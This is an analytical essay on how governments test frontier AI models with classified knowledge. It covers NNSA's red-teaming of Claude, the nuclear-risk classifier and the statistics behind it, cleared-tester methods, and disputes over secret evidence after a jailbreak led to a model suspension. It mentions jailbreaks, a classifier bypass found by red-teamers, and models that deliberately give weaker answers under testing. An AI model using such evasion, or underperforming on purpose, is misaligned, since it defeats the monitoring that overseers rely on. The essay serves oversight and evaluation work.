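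The best-documented case began in April 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, started testing Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Its specialists red-teamed the model, attacking it as a malicious user would, to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that Anthropic prepared the model through its partnership with Amazon Web Services and believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot later covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, though it planned to share them with scientific laboratories. Anthropic and the NNSA later built a classifier that detects worrying nuclear questions.

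The pilot shows that the route works, but not that it is fast enough to inform a release. Anthropic had released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, so the public was using the model while NNSA was still testing it. In its 2024 memorandum, the White House recognised the problem and told the Department of Energy to develop technical and legal tools for transferring models quickly and securely. But the memorandum's 30-day deadline started only once NNSA had the model "at an appropriate classification level", so a slow transfer would not have counted against it.

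Installing a model on an agency's classified network is risky for the developer because it puts a second copy of the weights where the developer can't inspect it. The developer also has to spare engineers for the installation, and they may need clearances to fix anything that breaks. The agency needs enough computing power to run a frontier model and has to run it without the developer's usual support. The benefit is that the questions and answers never leave the classified network, which justifies the effort when the questions are secret, especially in nuclear work.

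### Testing through the developer's own service

Cleared officials can instead test the model where it already runs. The developer gives them accounts, with the safeguards switched off if necessary, and they write questions that contain no classified information. They can still use their classified knowledge to choose a promising line of questioning and to judge the replies afterwards in a secure room.

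A team of cleared officials can test a model within days, and the developer keeps its weights. The officials also get the newest version of the model and the tools customers would have. This approach often works well for cyber tests, because the officials can build a practice network full of publicly known flaws and see how far the model gets.

An evaluator's questions can together reveal sensitive information even when each one is harmless. If a weapons specialist asks about 40 materials and keeps returning to one, anyone who reads the log learns which material interests a weapons specialist. Officials can mix in decoy questions, use accounts that don't identify their agency, and get the developer to promise not to keep the conversations. But decoy questions take time, and officials have to trust the developer's promise.

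A successful test may also cause a leak. If the model produces something that an official recognises as Restricted Data, that text is now on commercial servers, where uncleared engineers may have access to it. Asking the engineers to delete only that answer would confirm that it was right. The agency should settle before the test how the developer will dispose of the whole session, so that the request doesn't reveal which answers were right.

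Harmless questions are the sensible place to start when time is short. If a model does well on them, the agency has a reason to pay for a classified test. The agency learns less from a poor result, because the harmless questions may not resemble the classified ones closely enough.

### Using a cleared intermediary

A federally funded research and development centre is a private organisation that works for a government sponsor over the long term. Several of the Department of Energy's national laboratories are such centres, including Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons. Procurement rules give these centres more access to government and company data than ordinary contractors get. In exchange, they must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with companies for federal work.

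The sponsor agency commissions the test and supplies the classified questions, and the developer supplies the model under a non-disclosure agreement with the centre. The centre's staff run the test and write two reports, a full one for the agency and one that the developer's uncleared staff may read. An official must approve the second report before the centre releases it.

The pool of cleared people is large, but few of them are likely to know much about frontier models. Executive Gov reports that the Department of Energy has nearly 121,000 cleared employees enrolled in continuous vetting, of whom probably only a small fraction have that knowledge. Universities have more people who do, but find it hard to take part. At the March 2026 meeting, the same speaker urged DCSA to stop putting universities through a facility clearance process modelled on companies.

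An intermediary protects each side from the other, but it also holds both sides' secrets, so a thief or disloyal employee needs access to only one place to take both. It also adds a contract and a round of negotiation, which takes too long for a first test of a model due out next month. It suits a developer that expects regular testing and doesn't want to give its weights to an agency that might also become a customer or an investigator. The intermediary still depends on the agency for funding, and a developer that doubts its neutrality can ask to see the method and the unclassified part of the results.

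### What the United States has set up

Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called. The October 2024 memorandum put the institute in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing before release for every risk except nuclear, which went to the Department of Energy. It gave the NSA 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks, and gave the Department of Energy the same deadline to seek a nuclear testing capability that could use Restricted Data. For chemical and biological testing, which was further behind, it ordered a roadmap and a pilot project, and called for safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for weapons development.

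In November 2024 the institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to coordinate this work. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. The members lend specialists and equipment, and they work together to develop tests and to attack models. By May 2026 the taskforce included more than ten agencies.

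On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers covered to five (The Decoder, *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and often with safeguards reduced or removed. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that officials will test the models in classified environments, but NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing. The total is poor evidence of how much classified testing has happened, because NIST did not say how many of these evaluations used classified knowledge and CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified ones.

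Under the White House memorandum of 2024, agencies had to send their test results to the institute within 30 days, subject to the rules on classified information. The institute was also the government's main contact for warning developers that a model could seriously harm public safety and for recommending fixes. Today, according to NIST, evaluators from across the government regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements support information-sharing meant to encourage voluntary improvements to products. That leaves CAISI to turn classified results into something the developer's engineers are allowed to read, though the developer doesn't have to act on it.

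On 5 June 2026 President Trump revoked the 2024 memorandum. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) described it as outdated and as a burden on the adoption of AI. The replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is mainly about getting good models into the hands of soldiers and spies. It does contain useful pieces for cleared testing:

- a plan for an AI test range;
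- standard test methods at suitable levels of classification;
- a reserve of outside experts who can help the government;
- partnerships in which agencies attack models jointly with companies and help to vet their staff.

The new memorandum's public text contains no replacement for the old one's order to test frontier models for nuclear, chemical and biological misuse, or for its 30-day limit, though a classified annex might. Executive Order 14409, signed three days earlier, calls for a classified process to benchmark cyber capability. The voluntary agreements don't depend on the old memorandum, so agencies can continue nuclear and biological tests, but they no longer have a public deadline for them.

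CAISI stopped publishing its assessments after the administration told it in June to pause them while officials put the new order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd's office (2026) published a letter to two White House officials about the pause. The same two officials had been invited that spring to help manage CAISI, and in October the administration was planning to move three of CAISI's senior staff to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. These changes could reasonably leave a developer unsure who will read its results next year.

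### How cleared tests go wrong

The most likely failure is that the testers know the secrets but can't get the model to show its full ability. A weapons physicist may type each question once, get a vague answer and record a failure. Suppose the model solves a hard step in 15 per cent of attempts. A tester who asks once will see it fail 85 per cent of the time, while one who asks 20 times has a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker still has to recognise the correct answer, so the higher figure overstates the danger where answers are hard to check. But software attacks are easy to check, so asking once would badly understate the danger there.

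Signs of this failure include a score that jumps when a skilled engineer repeats the test, or a model that performs far worse for the cleared team than on comparable public tests. The remedy is to pair each specialist with somebody who works with models every day, and to give the model tools and many attempts. The 2024 memorandum also required tests for nuclear risks on models modified to perform better, such as through extra training. An agency that can't do any of this should report only that its testers did not find a capability, which is a much weaker claim than saying the model lacks it.

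Testers can also mistake a model's refusal for inability. Outright refusals are easy to spot in a transcript, but some models deliberately give a less detailed answer instead. Testing with the safeguards removed solves this, though the result no longer shows what an ordinary user could get. A complete test needs to score the model separately with and without safeguards.

A copy of a model on a classified network may be out of date, or may lack the search and coding tools that customers have. Testers can detect this by running the same unclassified questions inside and outside the network. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the classified results may not apply to the model that the developer is about to release. The check takes little effort, and without it the developer could easily dismiss bad results by saying that the tested copy was different.

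Harmless substitutes for secret questions can fail without anyone noticing. Cleared evaluators can check for this by running both sets of questions on a few older models inside the classified network. If the substitutes rank the models differently from the real questions, they are measuring something else, and officials should stop using them for screening.

Marking is also a weak point, since very few people may be qualified to do it. Two specialists who mark the same answers separately will often disagree about whether a half-right answer would help someone build a weapon. If a classified report contains only one person's marks, an uncleared developer cannot tell whether another specialist would have disagreed. The developer can at least ask how many people marked the answers and how often they agreed, and neither number should need to be secret.

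## Checking a safeguard against secrets the developer may not see

A developer that wants to catch people using its model to design a nuclear weapon has to know what their questions would look like, and much of that knowledge is classified. In August 2025 Anthropic and the NNSA announced that they had built a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, to label nuclear conversations with Claude as concerning or benign. The NNSA couldn't show Anthropic its secrets, which include Restricted Data, and Anthropic couldn't show the NNSA its users' conversations. Anthropic describes these limits on sharing, rather than the engineering, as the hardest part of the project. They worked around the limits with synthetic data, meaning test conversations that they invented.

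### From red-teaming to a classifier

After a year of red-teaming Claude in the pilot that began in April 2024, NNSA drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that distinguish someone developing a weapon from someone discussing nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list resembles a tear line because NNSA wrote it at a classification level that Anthropic's team could receive, though it isn't necessarily public.

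Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that checks conversations as they happen. To test it, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA, generated hundreds more, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

This meant that neither side had to hand over real secrets or real conversations. But NNSA's corrections can reveal secrets, as the marks on a classified test can, so an official should review them as a set.

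Anthropic learns little from NNSA about Claude itself. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic says that it runs no nuclear evaluations of its own, doesn't publish NNSA's results, and receives only "high-level metrics and guidance" from the agency. It therefore relies on NNSA both to decide what counts as dangerous and to judge how Claude performs.

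### What a test of about 300 prompts can show

Anthropic published three percentages from what it called preliminary testing, but not the exact number of prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reported that there were more than 300. The counts can be estimated from this figure and the percentages. The classifier's only errors were missed concerning prompts, which were 5.2 per cent of the concerning prompts and 3.8 per cent of all prompts. Concerning prompts therefore made up about 73 per cent of the test (3.8 ÷ 5.2). The smallest test of more than 300 prompts that fits these percentages has 12 misses.

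| Published figure | Percentage of what | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| 94.8% detected | Concerning synthetic prompts | 219 of 231 |
| No false alarms | Benign synthetic prompts | 0 of 85 |
| 96.2% labelled correctly | All synthetic prompts | 304 of 316 |

A somewhat larger test would also fit, and would narrow the ranges below a little.

With only 231 concerning prompts, the true detection rate could differ from 94.8 per cent by chance. Wilson's formula, a standard one for a proportion p measured on n cases, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of:

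(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For 219 out of 231, the interval runs from 91.1 to 97.0 per cent, so the classifier might miss between 3 and 9 per cent of such prompts.

Seeing no false alarms in 85 benign prompts gives reasonable confidence only that the true false alarm rate is below about 3.5 per cent. At that rate, the chance of seeing none would still be (1 − 0.035)⁸⁵, or about 5 per cent. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, Anthropic would have needed about 30,000 benign prompts with no false alarms. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but 85 prompts are too few to support that conclusion.

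Both calculations also assume that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful. Anthropic generated them from NNSA's examples, and a classifier that misses one prompt will probably miss close variants too. If the 231 prompts carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, the interval for the detection rate would widen to roughly 85 to 98 per cent.

According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the final score came from prompts already used to refine the classifier, that score is probably too high.

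### How many flags would be true

Press coverage led with the 96 per cent accuracy, but that number depends heavily on the mix of prompts. A program that labelled every prompt concerning would have scored 73 per cent on this test. On real traffic, where nearly every conversation is benign, a program that never flagged anything would be almost perfectly accurate but would miss every harmful conversation. The two kinds of error are also easy to confuse. Axios corrected its story after describing the 5.2 per cent as benign conversations that the classifier had labelled harmful.

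The share of flags that are true matters most to the people who review them, and it depends on how rare concerning conversations are. Anthropic has published no estimate of that. If, for illustration, 1 in 100,000 conversations were concerning, ten million conversations would include 100 concerning ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. False flags would far outnumber those 95 unless the false alarm rate were tiny.

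| False alarm rate | False flags | True flags | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% (the upper bound from the test) | 350,000 | 95 | About 1 in 3,700 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | About 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | About 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 100 | 95 | About 1 in 2 |

The first row is almost certainly too pessimistic. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, and the classifier is much less likely to flag conversations about other subjects, such as cooking. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 touches on nuclear subjects and the classifier never flags any others. Ten million conversations would then include about 10,000 nuclear ones. With a 3.5 per cent false alarm rate, roughly one flag in five would be true and about 350 would be false, a workload reviewers could easily handle.

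So the published result could hold whether the flags are nearly useless or very good. Anthropic could find out which by counting the flags in its logs and having staff check a sample.

### What live traffic revealed

Anthropic deployed the classifier as an experimental addition that monitors a percentage of Claude traffic, but did not say what percentage. The percentage matters as much as the detection rate. If the classifier monitored a tenth of all conversations, it would catch just under a tenth of the concerning ones.

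Anthropic describes the classifier as part of its system for identifying misuse, and doesn't say that it blocks answers. This is close to the meaning of "safeguards" in nuclear policy, which aim to deter the spread of weapons by detecting misuse early, according to AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025).

In real use, the classifier raised false alarms when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, flagging some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic's next layer of review, hierarchical summarisation, looks at several flagged conversations together, and with that context it correctly identified them as harmless. A second layer like this can remove many false flags, but it can't catch a conversation the classifier never flagged. These false alarms also show a limit of synthetic data, which can't include test prompts about a crisis that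 hasn't happened yet.

The classifier also flagged some deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were doing routine testing and didn't know it was running. This makes the test fairer, because they could not have tailored their prompts to the classifier. But Anthropic doesn't say how many such prompts the classifier caught or missed, and staff who openly ask for dangerous things may be easier to spot than someone trying to hide their purpose. Anthropic also reports that the classifier performs well on real traffic, but doesn't say how many conversations it has scanned, how many it flagged, or how many proved to be real attempts at misuse.

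Misses are very hard to count in live traffic. On the assumptions above, the classifier would miss about five concerning conversations in ten million, so reviewers would have to read roughly two million unflagged conversations to find one miss. A synthetic test can run 231 concerning prompts through the classifier immediately. This is probably the best argument for synthetic data, and it would hold even if there were no secrets to protect.

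A fixed set of prompts doesn't measure how well a classifier withstands someone trying to defeat it, though. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government red-teamers found weaknesses in the company's classifiers before and after deployment, including a way to bypass detection entirely. Anthropic fixed that weakness, which testing on ordinary prompts would not have revealed.

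A test score also does not show that a filter is switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a different set of Anthropic's filters was off for those chats for eleven months. An outside check of the nuclear classifier should therefore include records of where and when it ran.

### Whether a model without secrets can be tested for them

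Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, considers the project security theatre. She is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of AI. According to the institute's summary of her argument, a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

The argument also casts doubt on the red-teaming. If a model contains no secrets, testers will fail to extract any however good their questions are, so a year of probing that found nothing would not show that the probing was thorough. This matters for the classifier because NNSA drew on its red-teaming when it chose the indicators.

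Secrets can be assembled from public material. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information, and how the government then classified his work. A model that is trained on similar public material and can reason about physics might also produce something the government considers secret, even if its training data contains no classified documents.

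The classifier also doesn't depend on Claude's knowledge. It uses indicators from NNSA to flag conversations that appear to be about developing a weapon, so it could identify a person seeking help with one even if Claude's answers were useless. Anthropic could then investigate or close the account.

These replies rebut the claim that the classifier is pointless, but they don't resolve the doubt about how thorough the testing is. NNSA could address that doubt with a control experiment. Inside a classified network, one team would give a copy of the model a document containing real secrets. A second team, which had not seen the document, would then try to extract the secrets with its usual questions. If it couldn't, its failure to find anything in the ordinary model would be weak evidence that there was nothing to find. NNSA could share only the success rate with Anthropic.

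### Trusting the people who decide what is secret

NNSA chose the indicators, supplied the example prompts and confirmed the labels, and it belongs to the department that decides what counts as Restricted Data. If it left an important indicator off the list because releasing it would have revealed too much, the synthetic prompts would not cover that indicator either. The classifier could then score 100 per cent on those prompts and still miss every conversation containing the missing indicator. Anthropic would have no way of knowing, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the agency had left it out to protect a secret, by mistake, or to make the partnership look successful.

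NNSA has a strong reason to want a classifier that works, because preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is part of its job. The specialists who know the most about these weapons also work for NNSA and its laboratories, so a developer that refused to trust them would have to rely on people who know less. But neither this motive nor this expertise would help to catch an honest mistake.

Testing the finished classifier against the secrets would be a stronger check. Anthropic could put a copy of the classifier on a classified network, where specialists who had not helped write the list could run prompts they could never release. They would report only how many prompts they ran and how many the classifier caught. If it caught 95 of 100 synthetic prompts but only 60 of 100 secret ones, Anthropic would know that the list had a serious gap, though not what the gap was. NNSA's high-level metrics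 may already include a comparison like this, but neither side has announced one.

Without that comparison, the synthetic test shows that the classifier applies the releasable part of NNSA's knowledge fairly consistently. This is still useful because a classifier that failed on these prompts would be very unlikely to work on subtler ones, and the developer could reject it without anyone disclosing a secret. A pass is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how much NNSA had to leave out.

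### Adoption by other developers

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. A company spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. That seems optimistic, because another developer would need NNSA's agreement to receive the indicators and have to measure false alarms again on its own users.

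It is unclear whether any other developer has adopted the method. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes plans for shared threat models, evaluations and protective measures, but doesn't mention a second company using the classifier. This omission is weak evidence that no other company uses it, because the forum releases material from this work only after expert review, and a developer might prefer not to publicize what it monitors.

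The original partnership has also become less certain. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Anthropic had refused to drop its rules against using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. A week later, Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026) quoted an NNSA spokesperson as saying that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its Anthropic contracts and its uses of the company's technology. DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026) reported that the dispute was still affecting the NSA, a separate agency, in June.

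None of this establishes that NNSA has stopped testing Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists chemical and biological evaluations in its contents but no nuclear ones. Anthropic was already withholding NNSA's results when the partnership was active, so the omission is weak evidence that testing has stopped. Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the agency's help, but it would have no way to learn that NNSA's specialists had found a new indicator or that an old one no longer worked.

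## Telling a developer about classified evidence against its model

A developer can't fix a weakness or dispute a finding it hasn't been told about. If the evidence is classified, an official has to decide how much to tell the developer. On 2 June 2026 the US government committed to sharing classified assessments of AI models with developers "as appropriate". Ten days later it issued a directive that led Anthropic to shut off two models for all its customers. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specifics.

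### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The undertaking is in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to produce a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In that time they were also to produce a voluntary framework through which developers would let the government examine such models early. CAISI's testing agreements are separate, and its parent body, NIST, has only a consulting role under the order.

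The director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order is vague about whether the director determines only the threshold or also rules on each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adopts the broader reading and objects that one official would then both write the standard and apply it.

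Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The partners are meant to use early access to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, not before the public release as press accounts often say, so the public could wait longer.

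The order protects the developer's secrets in much more detail than it provides for telling the developer what the government finds. Government access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Only one clause covers disclosure to the developer. It directs the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but sets no deadline and doesn't name the official who decides what is appropriate. An agency could comply by sending either a one-line warning or a full transcript. An intelligence agency that asks another for a tear line gets an answer within seven days and has a right of appeal. A developer gets neither, and it couldn't sue for more, because under its closing section the order creates no enforceable right.

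Section 3 also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the voluntary review might help agencies find weaknesses before a model is released to the public. It also says the review could fail if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Developers that take part may face more probing questions about their training data and their own red-teaming. The details they hand over would also accumulate in federal systems that hackers have strong reasons to attack.

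### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House decided not to publish it. Nothing in the order makes the framework itself classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who, when asked, conceded that the material was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

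Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported some of the contents, citing sources briefed on White House meetings. A covered frontier model must have state-of-the-art capabilities, pose national security risks and be closed-source, which excludes models whose weights anyone can download. The framework doesn't clearly define the first two criteria. During the 30 days, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with restricted access and detailed logs of everyone who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. These terms would protect a developer's weights fairly well, but as reported, they add nothing to the order's clause on sharing assessments.

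The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), 6 October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*) and 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Nobody has reported a release since.

In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right signed a letter calling for the framework's release, as Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that litigates over the limits of executive power, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants' names and the criteria for granting access, and states that it does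 not want the classified benchmarks.

This secrecy hurts some developers more than others. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. People who spoke to Semafor said that companies not invited to the briefings might not opt in to the review because they know too little about it. Publishing the framework would not solve the problem of secret evidence, because a developer that knew every rule could still face a finding it isn't allowed to read.

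### The June 2026 directive

Claude Fable 5 is the public version of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities. The main events were these:

- Before 12 June: Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and described it in a report, which came to the government's attention, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.
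- 12 June: At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. It disabled them for all customers the same day.
- 26 June: The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.
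- 1 July: Anthropic began restoring global access to Fable 5, 19 days after shutting it off.

Most of what the public knows about the directive comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day. Anthropic said that the letter did not give specific details of the national security concern, and that the government had provided only verbal evidence. It understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards. It had seen a demonstration and reviewed a report that it believed was the basis of the directive. In Anthropic's view, the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor, already known software flaws that other companies' public models could also find.

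Anthropic also said that the US government, the UK AISI and private groups had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before the launch, and that none had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts, but that this directive didn't meet that standard. It called the episode a misunderstanding. Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing the flaw as minor, and outsiders can't check that description without the evidence.

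The government has published much less, and what it has published concerns Anthropic's conduct after the directive. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that the talks had yielded "significant progress" and that the company was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. When the controls ended, he wrote on X that officials had worked closely with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Bove (2026) understood him to mean that the model was now aligned with US interests, but the phrase Enterprise AI World quotes, "alignment across the US Government", could simply mean that the agencies now agreed. As reported, neither message describes the original danger.

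Protect Democracy alleges in its complaint that Commerce gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic's statement gives the time the letter arrived but no deadline.

According to MeriTalk, Commerce lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its cyber safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government. That doesn't settle who was right in June, because Anthropic was losing customers each day of the suspension and would have had good reason to add safeguards even if it still thought the flaw trivial. Based on the public record, officials could have overreacted to a small problem, or they could have had evidence that they never showed Anthropic.

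The dispute may have been partly about standards. In its post on the redeployment, Anthropic said the industry needed a consistent way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. It had begun drafting one, including a common definition of "universal jailbreak", with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Without a shared scale, the two sides could have agreed on what the model did and still disagreed about whether it justified a recall.

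It's also unclear how much of the evidence was classified. The report by Amazon's researchers probably wasn't when they wrote it, since it didn't come from the government, but an NSA assessment of the same flaw could have been classified. If the Amazon report was the only evidence, the government could have attached it to the letter or at least confirmed that it was the right document. Anthropic had to guess which evidence the government meant, and may have publicly rebutted the wrong evidence.

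### How outside experts read it

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concluded that the directive's most likely legal basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the Commerce Department uses to control goods and technology with civilian and military uses. Commerce regularly sends private letters under that act, but the article called the breadth of this letter unprecedented. It also noted that some observers suspected the administration of targeting Anthropic, because the Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk in February. The article argued that Commerce could end the speculation by explaining the threat, the steps that would remove it and whether other models might have the same weakness. A developer would need much the same information to respond.

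Others focused more on how the directive affected the voluntary framework. Four days after the directive, the Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic and suggested that it might preview how the administration would regulate AI. A commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, the right-leaning technology group that published *What Should Be Done* (2026), described the order as a de facto system of involuntary preapproval. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also written by Conner, reached nearly the same conclusion. Conner allowed that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objected that nobody could tell whether it was legitimate, and that the directive implicitly threatened every other developer.

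They could also point to OpenAI, which on 26 June released its GPT-5.6 models only as a limited preview. The company said that it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that the government had asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part, whereas Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) said the government had vetted them. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited by the Center for American Progress.

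The Center's quotation from OpenAI's announcement includes no finding against GPT-5.6. The request might have been based on a test result, the model's general strength, or caution after the Fable 5 affair. These events happened before the framework was complete, so they are weak evidence of how it works now. But they show why a voluntary process can still need procedural protections, because a company that has just watched a competitor lose its best model overnight is unlikely to refuse a poorly justified request.

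### How the law treats secret evidence elsewhere

Courts and legislatures have worked for decades on the conflict between protecting secrets and letting people answer accusations. Their solutions differ mainly in who may see the evidence and what the government must give up to keep it secret.

American criminal law gives the accused the strongest protection. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980, a judge may let prosecutors replace a classified document with an unclassified summary, or with a statement admitting the facts the document would tend to prove. If the defence wants to use classified information at trial, the judge may accept a substitute only if it leaves the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence. If no substitute is good enough and the Attorney General still refuses disclosure, the judge normally has to dismiss the charges, but can choose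 a lesser remedy, such as dropping one count or deciding the disputed point against the government. Prosecutors therefore have a reason to write a useful summary. Commerce had no such incentive in June, because it could keep its evidence secret without giving up its directive.

A civil case comes closer to the developer's position. In 2012 Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training range. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government had deprived the company of its property without due process. The court said the government should have told Ralls about the action it was taking, shown it the unclassified evidence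 and let it reply, but that Ralls had no right to see the classified evidence.

A developer in Anthropic's position could argue that the same rule entitled it to see an outsider's unclassified report. It's uncertain whether a court would agree. The export control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from most ordinary judicial review law, though not from constitutional claims. American courts have also long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners. The rule also helps little when all the important evidence is classified.

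Commerce's private letters to exporters are called "is-informed" letters because they inform one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. In August 2022 the chipmaker Nvidia disclosed that it had received one covering its A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia reported that the stated reason was a single sentence about the risk of military use in China and Russia. Commerce published general rules that October. Some of its regulations let officials give this notice orally if a written one follows within two working days, but the written notice doesn't have to include the evidence.

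This is tolerable for chips, because Nvidia only had to know which products it couldn't ship and to whom. A developer whose safeguard has failed can comply with a letter like that by switching the model off, but the letter doesn't help it make the model safe. The June directive also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so some engineers who might have worked on a repair weren't allowed to use the model.

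Britain uses special advocates, who are lawyers with security clearances. They represent someone in the closed part of a case, where the court hears secret evidence without that person present. Parliament introduced them for immigration cases in 1997 and extended closed hearings to civil claims generally in 2013. The advocate can read the secret evidence, cross-examine witnesses and argue that more of the evidence should be open. After reading it, the advocate may not discuss the case with the client without the court's permission. The advocate may therefore see a claim that the client could easily refute but be unable to ask the client about it.

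The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reduced this problem in 2009 in a case about control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects. It held that the government must tell suspects enough about the allegations for them to instruct their advocates effectively, even if that means revealing something it would rather keep secret. In 2011 the Supreme Court declined to apply the same minimum to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance. How much disclosure British courts require thus depends on what the person stands to lose.

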